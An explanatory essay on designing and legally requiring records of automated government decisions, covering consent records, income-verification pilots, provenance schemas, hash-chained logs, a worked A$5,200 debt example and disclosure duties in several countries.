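ISO/IEC TS 27560, published in 2023, sets out what an organisation should record about consent. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses to offer guidance and gather feedback for a possible future standard. *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA* (Pandit, Lindquist and Krog, 2024) compares the specification's fields with the GDPR's requirements. The table applies the main fields to an invented Medicaid applicant who lets a state agency see her payroll data.

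| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The person, the organisation responsible, and anyone else who receives the data | The applicant, the state Medicaid agency and a payroll-data company |
| Purpose | What the organisation will use the data for | Checking income for this application |
| Data | The types of data covered | Pay dates, gross pay and hours since 1 January |
| Notice | The notice she saw, and its language | Version 4, in Spanish |
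| Event | What happened, when, who did it and how | She gave consent at 10:14 on 3 March by pressing a button |
| Duration | How long the consent lasts | Until the agency decides this application |
| Withdrawal | How she can withdraw | A link in her account, or a phone call |

The notice entry should point to a saved copy, because a link to a web page is useless once the agency rewrites the page. Even then, as Pandit and colleagues emphasise, a consent record cannot establish on its own that the consent was valid, but it does give a reviewer the information to start from.

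The format has two weaknesses for government use. The version that Pandit and colleagues built makes the legal basis optional, but a determination record should require it. The format also seems to have no field for what would happen if the person refused. The closest field marks whether an item of data is necessary or optional. An agency should add an "if refused" field, because a reviewer cannot judge whether consent was free without knowing the consequence of refusing.

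The specification also describes a consent receipt, which tells the person what the organisation has recorded. It builds on the earlier Kantara consent receipt. As Pandit and colleagues read the Kantara format, the person supplied the receipt to the organisation. In the ISO version, the organisation keeps the record and issues the receipt. The ISO receipt requires only two fields of its own, an identifier and the format version, so Pandit and colleagues recommend copying the whole record into it. An applicant who received only those two fields could not tell whether the agency had recorded her choice correctly.

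### Income checks through a payroll account

US benefit agencies are testing a system in which consent does make a difference. From January 2027, some people on Medicaid must show that they work, study, train or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme, has developed an app called Emmy that can collect proof of income directly from payroll companies. A draft guide, *Eligibility Made Easy (Emmy)*, and the code for an early version, CMS's *Income Verification*, show how it works:

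1. The agency sends the applicant a link.
2. She finds her employer or payroll company and signs in to her account.
3. A commercial service, such as Argyle, retrieves her pay data.
4. She sees what the agency will receive and can add an explanation.
5. The agency gets a report in a standard format.

In the early version, the caseworker and the applicant received different reports. There may have been a harmless reason, such as an added case number, but the agency should keep both reports because the applicant agreed based on the one she saw.

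Supporters emphasise the speed of the process. CMS's head, Mehmet Oz, said people could verify their income "within seven minutes". Route Fifty's *States have more than one option for 2027 benefits verification* (2026) reports that in recent pilots most people who successfully connected an account finished in under 15 minutes, but that figure excludes everyone who never connected one. In 2025 Louisiana texted a link to just over 13,000 Medicaid members, and 894 of them, just under 7 percent, completed the check, according to KFF Health News' *Officials Show Little Proof That New Tech Will Help Medicaid Enrollees*. Arizona, which used its pilot only for food assistance, did not share its numbers.

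The other 12,000 or so people in Louisiana did not necessarily refuse. Some may have changed their phone number, taken the text for a scam or had no payroll account to connect. The ISO format has separate states for requested consent and refused consent. An agency should use them, because a caseworker could easily mistake silence for unwillingness to cooperate.

Stolzenberg, a vice president at Argyle, presents such checks as a way to reduce backlogs and refusals over missing paperwork. They can do that only for people who use them. By the end of September 2026, CMS's *Eligibility made easy* listed pilots of the income check in "a few states" and of the modules for the new work rules in one state. CMS could not take on new pilots then.

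When an applicant connects her account, the consent entry records real consent, because the agency could not have used her login without her. An applicant who declines can send payslips instead, but she still has to prove her income. Consent covers only how the agency gets the evidence. The agency's power to grant or refuse coverage comes from Medicaid law.

A state could also remove the need for consent. Employers already have to send wage reports to state unemployment agencies every quarter. *Modern Income Verification* (Garden-Monheit, Meuse and colleagues, 2026) proposes that employers report wages and hours every pay period, so that states could check most people's income automatically. This would help people who miss a text message and avoid commercial databases that can charge $15 or more for each check. But Garden-Monheit and colleagues warn that agencies should not judge eligibility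 on a single pay period, because earnings fluctuate.

 

An applicant using Emmy can see what the agency will receive and add information for the caseworker. A state that collects wage data by law, without asking for her consent, could let her do the same.

### When someone withdraws

Suppose an agency in the EU runs a similar check. A claimant connects her payroll account on 3 March, the software calculates a monthly income of €1,400, and the agency refuses her benefit on 10 March. On 1 April she withdraws her consent.

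The refusal stands because, under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the data unlawful. If she thinks the decision was wrong, she has to ask for a review. But the agency must stop retrieving new payslips, and it will need other evidence the next time she applies.

She might be able to challenge the refusal if her consent had never been valid, for example because the agency had hidden the option to send documents instead. The agency would then have had no consent to rely on in March. The ISO format distinguishes consent that someone has ended from consent that proved invalid, and a determination record should too.

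If someone withdraws consent to an automated decision before the agency makes it, and the agency has no other legal ground for automating it, a person must decide the case. If they withdraw consent afterwards, the decision still stands, but they can use their right to human intervention.

The €1,400 is harder to deal with because the agency inferred it from her payslips. The GDPR lets people demand erasure when they withdraw consent and no other legal ground remains, with exceptions for legal duties, public tasks and legal claims. The agency will probably need to keep the figure as evidence of why it refused her in March, but it should block new uses that depended on her consent, such as a fraud score. It can find copies of the figure only if each inferred result is still linked to its inputs. If the agency has used her data to train a model, those links will not remove the data's influence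 on the model.

Australia's draft bill addresses inferred data at an earlier stage, by treating derived information as collected. The consultation paper gives the example of a company that records an order for a halal meal and later uses it to infer the customer's religion. The company would be collecting sensitive information when it made or used that inference, so it would need consent then unless an exception applied. But the bill's new right to erasure covers only large digital platforms, so a person could not use it to make a benefits agency delete an inference.

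When she withdraws, the agency should keep the consent record and add the withdrawal as a new event with its own date, because it may still have to prove that she had agreed in March. GovStack, which publishes specifications for digital government services, requires systems to be able to keep all changes to consent records as tamper-proof revisions. The agency can store the payslips separately, so that it can delete them when it no longer needs them and still keep the proof of consent.

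The withdrawal should also stay out of any risk score. Otherwise, a fraud model could start flagging people who withdraw as suspicious, which would penalize the claimant for using a right that the law lets her use without detriment.

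## Data formats, logs and a complete example

An agency with hundreds of thousands of files has to store each field of the determination record as data that a program can check. A caseworker can trace one debt back to its inputs by reading the file, but at that scale the agency needs software to follow the links between debts and inputs, for example to find every copy of an income figure after a claimant withdraws her consent.

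### From fields to data

In the averaging example, software produced a debt of A$5,200 for an invented claimant who owed nothing. Her agency might store its figure for her fortnightly income as follows. The format is JSON, which pairs names with values:

```json
{
  "statement": "Income was A$1,000 a fortnight",
  "kind": "calculated value",
  "derived_from": ["tax-total-2025-26"],
  "rule": "income averaging, version 3.2",
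  "assumption": "She earned the same amount every fortnight",
  "evidence_for_assumption": []
}
```

The empty brackets on the last line mean the agency has no evidence for the assumption. Programmers can check such data automatically by writing a schema, a set of rules about which names must appear and what values they can have. If the schema also required at least one item of evidence for every assumption, the system could block the debt notice.

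Passing a schema check can mean very little, though. Brandes planted 164 defects, one at a time, in three made-up decision records and checked the results against a schema Brandes had written earlier. The schema caught all 51 missing required fields but none of the other 113 defects, which included blank answers and rules that relied on evidence missing from the record. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that explained the decision were blank. Brandes chose the mix of defects, so 51 out of 164 is not a realistic detection rate, but the blank record shows that an agency's count of "valid" records could include some that don't explain the decision.

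Further checks can find blanks and contradictions. Brandes added three, which test, for example, whether the record lists the evidence its rule needs and whether the record was created within 24 hours of the decision. But no general check can distinguish a specific answer from a stock phrase. The five example records that came with the schema cover subjects as different as data labels and software, yet they all use the same wording to explain how to challenge the decision.

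Real forms have this problem too. Online platforms in the EU must submit their reasons for removing content to a public database. Brandes graded 25 of these statements, from 25 platforms, with a language model and then checked the grades. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. The sample is small and the platforms are private companies rather than government agencies, but caseworkers with long queues also have reason to enter whatever the form will accept.

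### Recording where each statement came from

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a standard model for provenance from the organisation that sets web standards. It has three basic concepts:

- An **entity** is a thing, which can be physical, digital or conceptual, such as a payslip or an income figure.
- An **activity** happens over time and uses or produces entities.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's work.

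In the claimant's case, the A$26,000 tax total and the A$1,000 fortnightly income are entities. The averaging is an activity that used the tax total and generated the fortnightly income. The agents are the program and the agency it acted for. The averaging rule is a "plan", PROV's term for the steps an agent intended to follow. A plan is also an entity, so it can have its own provenance, including who wrote it and which version it replaced.

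A PROV agent can be running software, but the author of a determination must be a person or office that the law recognises. An agency that copied the software's name into the "decider" field would repeat Michigan's mistake with "batch".

Using something is also different from deriving a result from it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, a program could load the claimant's own income reports and then ignore them. The "derived from" entry for her A$1,000 should then list only the tax total, or a reviewer might think the agency had considered her reports.

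### Turning provenance into explanations

Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) showed in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* that a program can write explanations from such links. They worked for three months with the UK's data protection regulator and built a fictitious lender. Its model estimated the probability that an applicant would fail to repay. The system rejected applications above 50 percent, approved those at 20 percent or below, and sent the rest to a simulated loan officer.

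One application was for a $35,000 loan to consolidate debts. The model estimated the risk at about 35 percent and recommended approval, but the simulated officer rejected it. The provenance data linked the rejection to the officer, the application, the credit history, the credit score, the recommendation and the review policy in force at the time.

The applicant could choose from a list of questions, such as whether software alone had made the decision. The program then filled the gaps in a prepared sentence with the relevant provenance data. In a sample answer on the Open Provenance website, the lender explains that it automatically approved a loan using the application, a credit reference and a credit score. A program that only fills gaps cannot make up a source as a language model might, but it will repeat any wrong entry in the data.

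Huynh and colleagues identified 13 types of explanation and built eight. They left out three on fairness and bias because experts do not agree on how to define those terms, and two that depended on human choices outside the system, such as how the lender had set its thresholds. They did not test whether applicants understood the explanations. They could show that the model had never received a piece of data, but not whether data it had received affected the result. They also could not determine whether an officer's involvement was meaningful.

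### The Decision Event Schema

PROV has no specific category for the reason behind an action, and it does not record whether a person overrode the software. Oleg Solozobov designed the Decision Event Schema, published in April 2026, to put such information in the same record as the technical data. According to *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, organisations now spread this information across separate logs for models, rules and computer systems, and the laws and standards that call for records do not supply a format.

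Every record must have ten fields: the schema version, the decision's identifier, the type of decision, the type of logic, the output, whether a human overrode it, the time, a sequence number, a hash chain (explained below) and the level of detail. There are three levels:

| Level | Estimated size | Contents | The A$5,200 debt at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 200–500 bytes | The ten required fields | A rule produced a debt of A$5,200 and nobody overrode it |
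| Sampled | 2–5 KB | Also the inputs and a shortened account of the logic | Also the tax total and the averaging rule |
| Full | 5–20 KB | All six groups of fields | Also the system that supplied the total, and known problems with the data |

The six groups correspond to six ways in which records deteriorate. The fields for human overrides, for example, are meant to keep overrides visible after they become routine. Solozobov found that other authors had already proposed all but one of the six groups in some form. The new one covers links between systems, and it would have helped most with Robodebt. It includes a field for the data format that one system expects from another. The benefit agency could have specified there that it needed income by fortnight, and an annual total would then have failed the check on arrival.

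Solozobov compared the schema with more than 25 existing formats and found that none of them covered all four areas of models, rules, governance and links between systems. The closest was the decision log of Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that applies an organisation's rules. That log records the rule, the input and the result, but not the model's details or human overrides. The comparison is a useful survey, but it is weaker evidence that the schema is better, because Solozobov also chose the four areas. The schema would have done worse in a comparison based on appeal rights and consent, because it has no group for either.

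The schema requires a name and a reason when a person overrides the software or decides alone, but not when a person accepts the software's output. Accepting the output is therefore less work than overriding it, as it is in Nevada's appeals process. An agency that adopts the schema should also require a name and a reason when a person accepts the output.

No agency has reported using the schema. Solozobov assessed it by estimating, from published speeds, how much its larger records would slow down secure logging systems. A simple hash chain that handles about 130 records a second might manage only 3 to 13 full records a second. That is too slow for card payments but fast enough for most benefits. Revenue NSW issued about 1.6 million garnishee orders in its busiest reported year, and even at three a second, one computer process could record them all in about six days. The lightweight level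 mainly saves time and space, which a benefits agency does not need to save, so the agency should keep a full record of every decision that goes against someone.

A follow-up, *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), proposes a five-level scale for judging whether the evidence about a decision is good enough to reconstruct it. Its companion software, *Decision Trace Reconstructor* (2026), reconstructs decisions from fragments. A trial on 140 synthetic scenarios and three real incidents known from public sources suggests that the method is workable, but it cannot show how often real agencies' records would be adequate.

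### How a hash chain works

A hash is a short fingerprint that a formula calculates from data. SHA-256, a widely used formula, turns a record of any length into 64 characters. Changing one digit of the record gives a completely different hash. A hash chain uses this to make later changes visible:

1. The agency writes the record in a standard layout, so that the same content always gives the same hash.
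2. It adds the hash of the previous record.
3. It calculates a new hash from the two together and stores it.
4. It puts that hash in the next record, and so on.

If *r*ₙ is the content of record *n* and *H* is the formula, then the record's hash is *h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Suppose record 501 documents the claimant's debt, and someone later changes "no evidence" in it to "contract for regular hours". The record no longer matches its hash. If the person recalculates that hash, record 502 no longer matches, because it contains the old hash. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

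An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from 501 onwards and leave no break in the chain. To guard against this, the agency has to regularly give its latest hash to someone it does not control, such as the state auditor. The recalculated chain would then not match the hash the auditor holds. Some systems publish their hashes on a public blockchain for the same purpose, but it is enough for the auditor to write them in a notebook.

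The hash chain proves only that nobody has altered an entry since a certain time, not that the entry was true. If a caseworker typed "employer confirmed regular hours" without calling the employer, the chain would preserve the false entry. Brandes built an example in which a record falsely described a split decision as unanimous and still passed every check. The only way to expose it was to compare it with another log that the decision-maker had not written. For the claimant's debt, the comparison could be with the agency's phone log or the employer's own account.

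A chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. A missing sequence number can show that someone deleted a record, but a phone call that the caseworker never logged leaves no gap in the numbering.

Hash chains would still prevent some real abuses. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, one of whom described colleagues changing records in bulk before an audit and changing them back afterwards. If an outsider had held the earlier hashes, the auditor could have spotted the first change immediately.

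### Versions and corrections

An agency should store the outcome of each decision, along with the versions of the rule, model and settings that produced it, even if it stores every input and could recalculate the decision. Verraes (2019), in *Eventsourcing Patterns*, advises storing the decision because the rules may have changed by the time it is recalculated, and the new answer may be different.

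Recalculation is even less reliable when an official has used a language model to search documents or draft reasons. *When AI Makes the Record Unprovable*, a summary by ChatGPT of Daniel Verloop's work on Dutch administrative law, published by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, explains that the documents, the official's access rights, the instructions and the model can all change, and that the same model can answer differently the second time. Repeating the search therefore does not show what the official saw. According to the summary, Verloop wants the case file to include what the system found, its settings and what the official adopted, and wants agencies to keep this material until any appeal is over. Before buying the product, the agency also needs to secure a contractual right to export this material from the vendor's system.

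When an agency corrects a decision, it should add a new record and leave the old one unchanged. In the Decision Event Schema, once the system has calculated a record's hash, any later information goes into a separate record that points back to the original. PROV can describe the second record as a "revision" of the first. If the tax office later supplied the dates of the claimant's job, the agency would add a record that reduced her debt to zero. A reviewer could then see both the correct result and what the agency knew when it first demanded the money.

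### Documents about the whole system

Some information is the same for thousands of cases, so it makes sense to store it once. Nicholas Caputo proposes a Model and System Dossier for this in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. For each AI system that an agency uses in its decisions, the dossier would document the system's purpose, its versions, and how the agency evaluated and monitors it. A determination record would then link to the version of the dossier in force on the day of the decision instead of repeating this information.

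US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", so writing a few hundred good dossiers looks realistic. Caputo also proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly, which would give agencies a reason to write the dossiers.

Caputo adds a "material-model-change trigger", a test for deciding when an update to a system in effect amends the rule the system applies. If it does, the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. ICE's removal of "release" from its risk tool would be an obvious candidate.

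A dossier cannot replace the individual record. It could show that an agency had tested its averaging rule, but not that the rule was wrong for this claimant. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) therefore argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* for record-keeping that lets reviewers examine both individual decisions and the process as a whole.

### Reconstructing a decision without understanding the model

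A reviewer reconstructs a decision by establishing what went in, which version ran, what came out and what people did with it. Interpreting a model requires explaining why its internal calculations turned those inputs into that output, which is often much harder. According to the summary of Verloop's work, reviewers frequently need only the reconstruction.

Anyone with the inputs and the rule can check a Robodebt calculation by repeating the division, and a reviewer can check many generated summaries against the original call. The risk scores in the Dutch childcare scandal are harder to check. A reconstruction would have shown that nationality was one of the inputs, which the civil servants needed to know, but not how much it had raised a particular family's score.

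Reviewers can sometimes find out whether nationality affected a score without looking inside the model. If the tax authority had kept the exact version of the model and the family's data, it could have run the model again with only the nationality changed. A large drop in the score would have been strong evidence that nationality mattered. If the score had stayed the same, the authority still could not have ruled out discrimination, because other data, such as neighbourhood, can stand in for nationality.

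Hon Bor So has proposed a rubric for judging whether a public record contains enough for a reconstruction. Its eight fields are:

- **F1:** which decision the record concerns
- **F2:** the setting in which the system operates
- **F3:** what the AI or algorithm contributed
- **F4:** what people contributed
- **F5:** which data the system used, and its scope
- **F6:** the outcome
- **F7:** how someone can review or audit the decision
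- **F8:** whether the record as a whole is sufficient

In a pilot, So tried the rubric on ten records from the UK government's public register and then clarified the scoring rules. The published summary gives no scores and describes the rubric as "not a validated instrument". The choice of records also limits what the pilot could show, because each entry in the register describes a tool rather than one person's case, under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The rubric allows for this by separating a type of decision from a single instance of it. A determination record should meet the test for a single instance, which is stricter.

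*Measuring Decision-Record Reconstructability in Intelligent Systems*, by So, scores records from 0 to 12 on six fields. The main test used 60 reports of self-driving cars handing control back to a human, and a supplementary test used 46 UK public-sector records. In a pilot note that does not claim general results, So plans versions of a structured record that would also preserve narrative cues. A determination record could preserve such cues by leaving room for a few ordinary sentences.

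### The complete record of a A$5,200 debt

The claimant worked for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, from July to December 2025, and drew benefit for the other 13. Suppose that an invented Australian agency then sends her a debt notice automatically, under a law that treats its computer's decisions as the department head's. If the agency kept a full and honest record, it would look like this:

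| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Repay A$5,200; issued 14 September 2026 at 2:10 a.m. |
| Decider | No person considered the case; deemed author: the head of the department |
| Legal power | Power to recover benefit that the agency overpaid; requires an actual overpayment |
| Approver of the system | The director of debt recovery, who approved averaging rule 3.2 on 2 June 2026 |
| Drafter of the reasons | Letter template 12; nobody read the letter before it went out |
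| Sourced fact A | Her employer paid her A$26,000 between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026. Source: tax office file, 1 August 2026 |
| Sourced fact B | She reported no income in any of the 13 fortnights when she drew benefit. Source: her online reports, January to June 2026 |
| Match | The tax and benefit files have the same name, birth date and tax number; nobody investigated the difference in income |
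| Inferred result C | She earned A$1,000 a fortnight. Derived from A by averaging rule 3.2 |
| Assumption behind C | She earned the same amount in every fortnight |
| **Evidence for that assumption** | **None** |
| Inferred result D | The agency overpaid her A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. Derived from C by benefit formula 9 |
| Contact with her | Letter of 3 August 2026 asking her to explain; no reply by 31 August |
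| Software | Debt calculator 7.1, which uses fixed rules and no AI model; system dossier version 4 |
| Options offered | Issue a debt or close the case; no option to refer it to an officer |
| Who can replace the decision | An agency review officer, then the Administrative Review Tribunal; both can take new evidence and substitute a decision |
| Consent | No entry; the agency obtained the tax data under a statute |
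| Earlier versions | None |
| Integrity | Record 501, with its own hash and the hash of record 500 |

A reviewer would start from the A$5,200 and follow the links back through D to C, where the error is. C depends on an assumption, and the next entry shows that the agency had no evidence for it. The claimant's own reports, recorded in fact B, also contradict the assumption. The reviewer then only needs to know when she worked. Her payslips show that the job ended in December, so she had no income to deduct while she drew benefit, and the reviewer can substitute a debt of zero.

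The assumption and results C and D are false, but the record is a true account of how the agency arrived at the debt and what evidence it lacked. Brandes constructed a similar case about changes to the registered plan of a clinical trial. A rule covered only changes made after the trial began, but the system had applied it to an earlier one. The record accurately showed that the system had never compared the two dates. The record passed all the automatic checks, and a reader could still find the mistake by applying the rule to the evidence. Brandes therefore counts a record as sufficient if it describes the decision truthfully and lets a reader explain, limit, repeat and challenge the decision, even if the decision was wrong.

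A less detailed record could easily hide the error. If it contained only "Income: A$1,000 a fortnight. Source: tax office", the reviewer might ask the tax office, which would confirm that it held a total of A$26,000. That is exactly 26 fortnights at A$1,000, so the figure would seem correct.

If the agency made the evidence field compulsory, staff might type "tax office data" to get past it, so someone would have to read a sample of the entries. The options field shows another fault in the software, which could only issue a debt or close the case and so had no option for a claimant whose income it could not establish.

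### Storage, privacy and security

Storage is the smallest cost. At 20 KB each, full records of 1.6 million decisions would take 32 GB, which fits on a phone. Call recordings and scanned documents need far more space, but agencies already have to store many of them. Adapting old systems to record each step would probably cost more than storage, and so would the staff time.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the record brings together tax, benefit and sometimes medical data that used to be kept separately. Solozobov suggests storing personal inputs as hashes instead of readable values. This would work badly for the claimant's income. A computer can hash every whole-dollar amount up to a million in about a second, so anyone who stole the record could work out the income unless the agency had added a secret value before hashing. A reviewer who saw only the hash also could not repeat the division.

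Solozobov recommends encrypting inputs that a reviewer must be able to read and having a trusted party hold a copy of the key. If each person's data has its own key, the agency can later make the data unreadable by destroying that key, without breaking the hash chain. The agency should not destroy the key while the person can still appeal, because that would destroy the evidence for their case.

Detailed records can also help people cheat. If a fraud system ignores differences below A$500, for example, and the agency publishes that threshold, people would learn that they could under-report by A$499 without being flagged. The agency can give the claimant her own data, the calculation and the reasons, while showing the selection threshold only to reviewers and auditors. It should also give her the averaging rule, because that rule produced the debt and she cannot contest the debt without it.

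Lawyers may have another reason to advise recording less. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Documentation Paradox* (2026) warns companies that opponents in a lawsuit can demand their AI prompts, transcripts and logs, and that a transcript may contradict the official minutes. A government lawyer could give an agency the same warning. But if the transcript of the claimant's phone call contradicts the summary in her file, she and the reviewer ought to know.

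The lawyers' stronger point is that staff may stop writing down their doubts if every passing thought could end up in court. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping only the AI material that affects the evidence or reasons in a case, which is roughly the limit Verloop sets. If a caseworker asks a chatbot to summarise a phone call with the claimant, the recording, the draft and the final version would all go into the claimant's record, but a question about how to spell "garnishee" would not.

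## Which parts of the record the law already requires

No country appears to require everything in the record of the A$5,200 debt, but several require parts of it. Most of these laws cover what an agency must tell people, and few specify what it must store. A duty to explain still affects record-keeping, because an agency that has deleted the inputs to a decision cannot truthfully explain it a year later.

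### France's four items

When a French agency bases a decision about someone on an algorithm, it must say so in the decision. Since 2017 the person has also been able to ask for four things, which the agency has to provide in an intelligible form:

1. how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way
2. the data it processed and where they came from
3. the parameters it applied to the person's situation, with their weights if it used any
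4. the operations it carried out

The duty covers simple rules as well as AI, so the invented claimant could have used it to learn much about how the agency reached its decision. The second item would give her the A$26,000 figure and its source, the tax office. The third and fourth would show that the agency had divided this by 26, and she would probably realise that it had treated her as working all year. But the agency would not have to state that assumption or admit that it had no evidence for it. It could also withhold anything the law protects as secret.

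In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets agencies make some decisions entirely by algorithm. The agency cannot use sensitive data, such as health information, and if someone appeals to the agency, the algorithm cannot decide the appeal alone. The agency must also understand the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail how the algorithm handled the case. The Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval cannot be the sole basis for a decision. This limit covers only fully automated decisions, so it might not have applied to the self-learning model in the Dutch childcare scandal, because civil servants reviewed the claims the model flagged. If the limit had applied, the model might have failed the test.

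Since July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if it lacks the required notice. An agency that fails to supply the four items faces less risk, because the person must first complain to a commission on access to documents and then, if necessary, go to court.

The legislature has made a large exception for universities that rank applicants with their own software. When an applicant asks, these universities only have to disclose their criteria, how they examined the application, and the academic reasons for the decision. In 2020 the Constitutional Council added that each university must publish its criteria after the admissions round and say how far it used algorithms. Evidence of compliance is limited. In November 2024 France's Defender of Rights, an independent ombudsman, called for stronger guarantees of transparency and human involvement in public-service algorithms, which suggests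 that the existing duties were not working well enough.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has a similar list in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Under the directive, a full explanation describes the system's role, the data and their source, the criteria and operations applied to them, the output, and the main factors behind the decision. It also describes how the person can challenge the outcome, which the French list does not include.

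Other duties depend on how much harm the system could do. Before using it, the agency completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with small, brief and reversible effects, and level IV covers those with very serious and permanent effects. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision and the agency must send an explanation with any refusal. At level II the agency can wait for the person to ask for an explanation, and at level I it can publish a general explanation of common outcomes.

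This spares agencies from writing individual explanations of trivial decisions, but it also lets them score their own systems. An agency with an averaging rule might argue that a debt belongs at level II because it is reversible, since the agency can always refund the money. No human would then have to look at the claimant's case. If she had missed her rent to pay the debt, a refund a year later would undo little of the harm.

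The directive also requires agencies to document the decisions their systems make. It binds federal departments as government policy rather than as an Act of Parliament. The government can therefore update it easily, and has done so several times since 2019, but people have a weaker basis for enforcing it in court.

### Logs and explanations in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits or to reclaim them. These systems must be able to log events automatically while they run. An agency that uses such a system must keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

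Six months is often too short for a dispute about a benefit. Hyon Pak, for example, learned in 2016 of fraud findings that Michigan had made in December 2014. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would have had none left to show him. "A suitable period" ought to mean at least until the last appeal deadline has passed, but it would be safer to specify this in national law.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an authority relies on a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The authority must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules for uses such as benefits until 2 December 2027.

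Even then, many important systems will fall outside the AI Act, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The averaging program behind the A$5,200 debt was one of these, and most of MiDAS probably was too. An agency that uses such a program doesn't owe anyone an explanation under the Act, even if the program causes enormous harm.

The GDPR covers simple calculations too. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-information company, found her credit inadequate. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing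 her how different data would have changed the result might help.

The company could not refuse just by citing trade secrets. It would have to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against her right to know. The ruling concerns a private company, but the same right of access applies to public authorities that make fully automated decisions. For inferred results, this right may be more useful than the French list, because once a person learns that a correct end date for her job would have removed the debt, she knows which document to look for.

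### The United Kingdom's new test

The UK kept the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions after it left the EU, but relaxed them on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions, so a reviewer needs the date of a decision to know which rules governed it.

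Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* lists four safeguards. The organisation must tell people that it is using an automated process, let them make representations, offer them meaningful human intervention, and let them contest the decision. The first supplies part of the software entry in a determination record. The other three concern review but do not guarantee that the person who intervenes can replace the decision.

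The safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a significant decision. The equivalent rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same words. According to Stevens & Bolton, draft guidance from the UK data protection regulator says a human decision-maker should understand the basis of the system's output and have real authority to override it. An agency that says a clerk made the decision therefore has good reason to record what the clerk saw and could change.

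Ministers can change this test by making regulations that declare whether a given type of case involves meaningful human involvement. They could in theory declare that approving a batch of orders from a traffic-light report is enough. Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public*, written before the Act passed, objected to such powers. It also objected that the police would no longer have to log why they had looked at someone's personal data, which would remove a useful entry from their decision logs.

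The regulator will set out more detailed rules in a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require it to write the code, as reported in Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026).

The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard cannot fill the remaining gaps, because its entries describe tools rather than individual decisions. Central government bodies must follow it as a matter of policy, not law. UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, a private member's bill, proposed making impact assessments and transparency standards compulsory. In the debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a speaker cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's point that the only safeguards for automated decisions are in data protection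 law. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a broader AI law. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that people should know when AI is used in decisions that affect them.

### Fewer individual duties in the United States

A US federal agency that denies a written application must normally give a brief statement of its grounds. This old administrative-law duty applies whether or not the agency used software, but it does not require the agency to identify the software or trace its inputs. For the benefits it covers, the law on computer matching also requires an agency to verify a mismatch independently before acting on it.

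The White House budget office added rules for "high-impact" AI in an April 2025 memo, M-25-21. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system, assess its impact, monitor it and ensure human oversight. They must also offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. A 2024 memo had required agencies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, but M-25-21 replaced that memo and dropped the requirement. This weakens the right to appeal, because people who do not know that AI was involved are unlikely to ask for human review.

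States have mostly regulated whole systems. New York's governor signed a law on 19 December 2025 that requires state agencies to assess the impact of automated decision-making and disclose their tools, according to LegiList's *S 7599* (2025). California already has an inventory of high-risk systems. A bill there, California Legislature's *SB 1248 (Cabaldon)*, would have gone further by barring agencies from basing an adverse determination solely on a system's output. One committee passed it 13 to 0 despite opposition from several labour groups, including a large public employees' union. Another committee held it back on 14 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026).

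### What Australian agencies disclose

An older Australian duty comes close to requiring agencies to separate facts from inferences. When an Act requires written reasons, the agency must normally set out its findings on the important questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them. In its reasons for the A$5,200 debt, the agency would have to state its finding that the claimant earned A$1,000 a fortnight and cite the tax total as evidence, so a reader could fairly easily see the gap between the two.

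But no general law requires an agency to tell people that software made the decision. Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) guidance calls it good practice to include this duty in new laws. It also suggests that agencies consider not using computers in reviews of earlier decisions.

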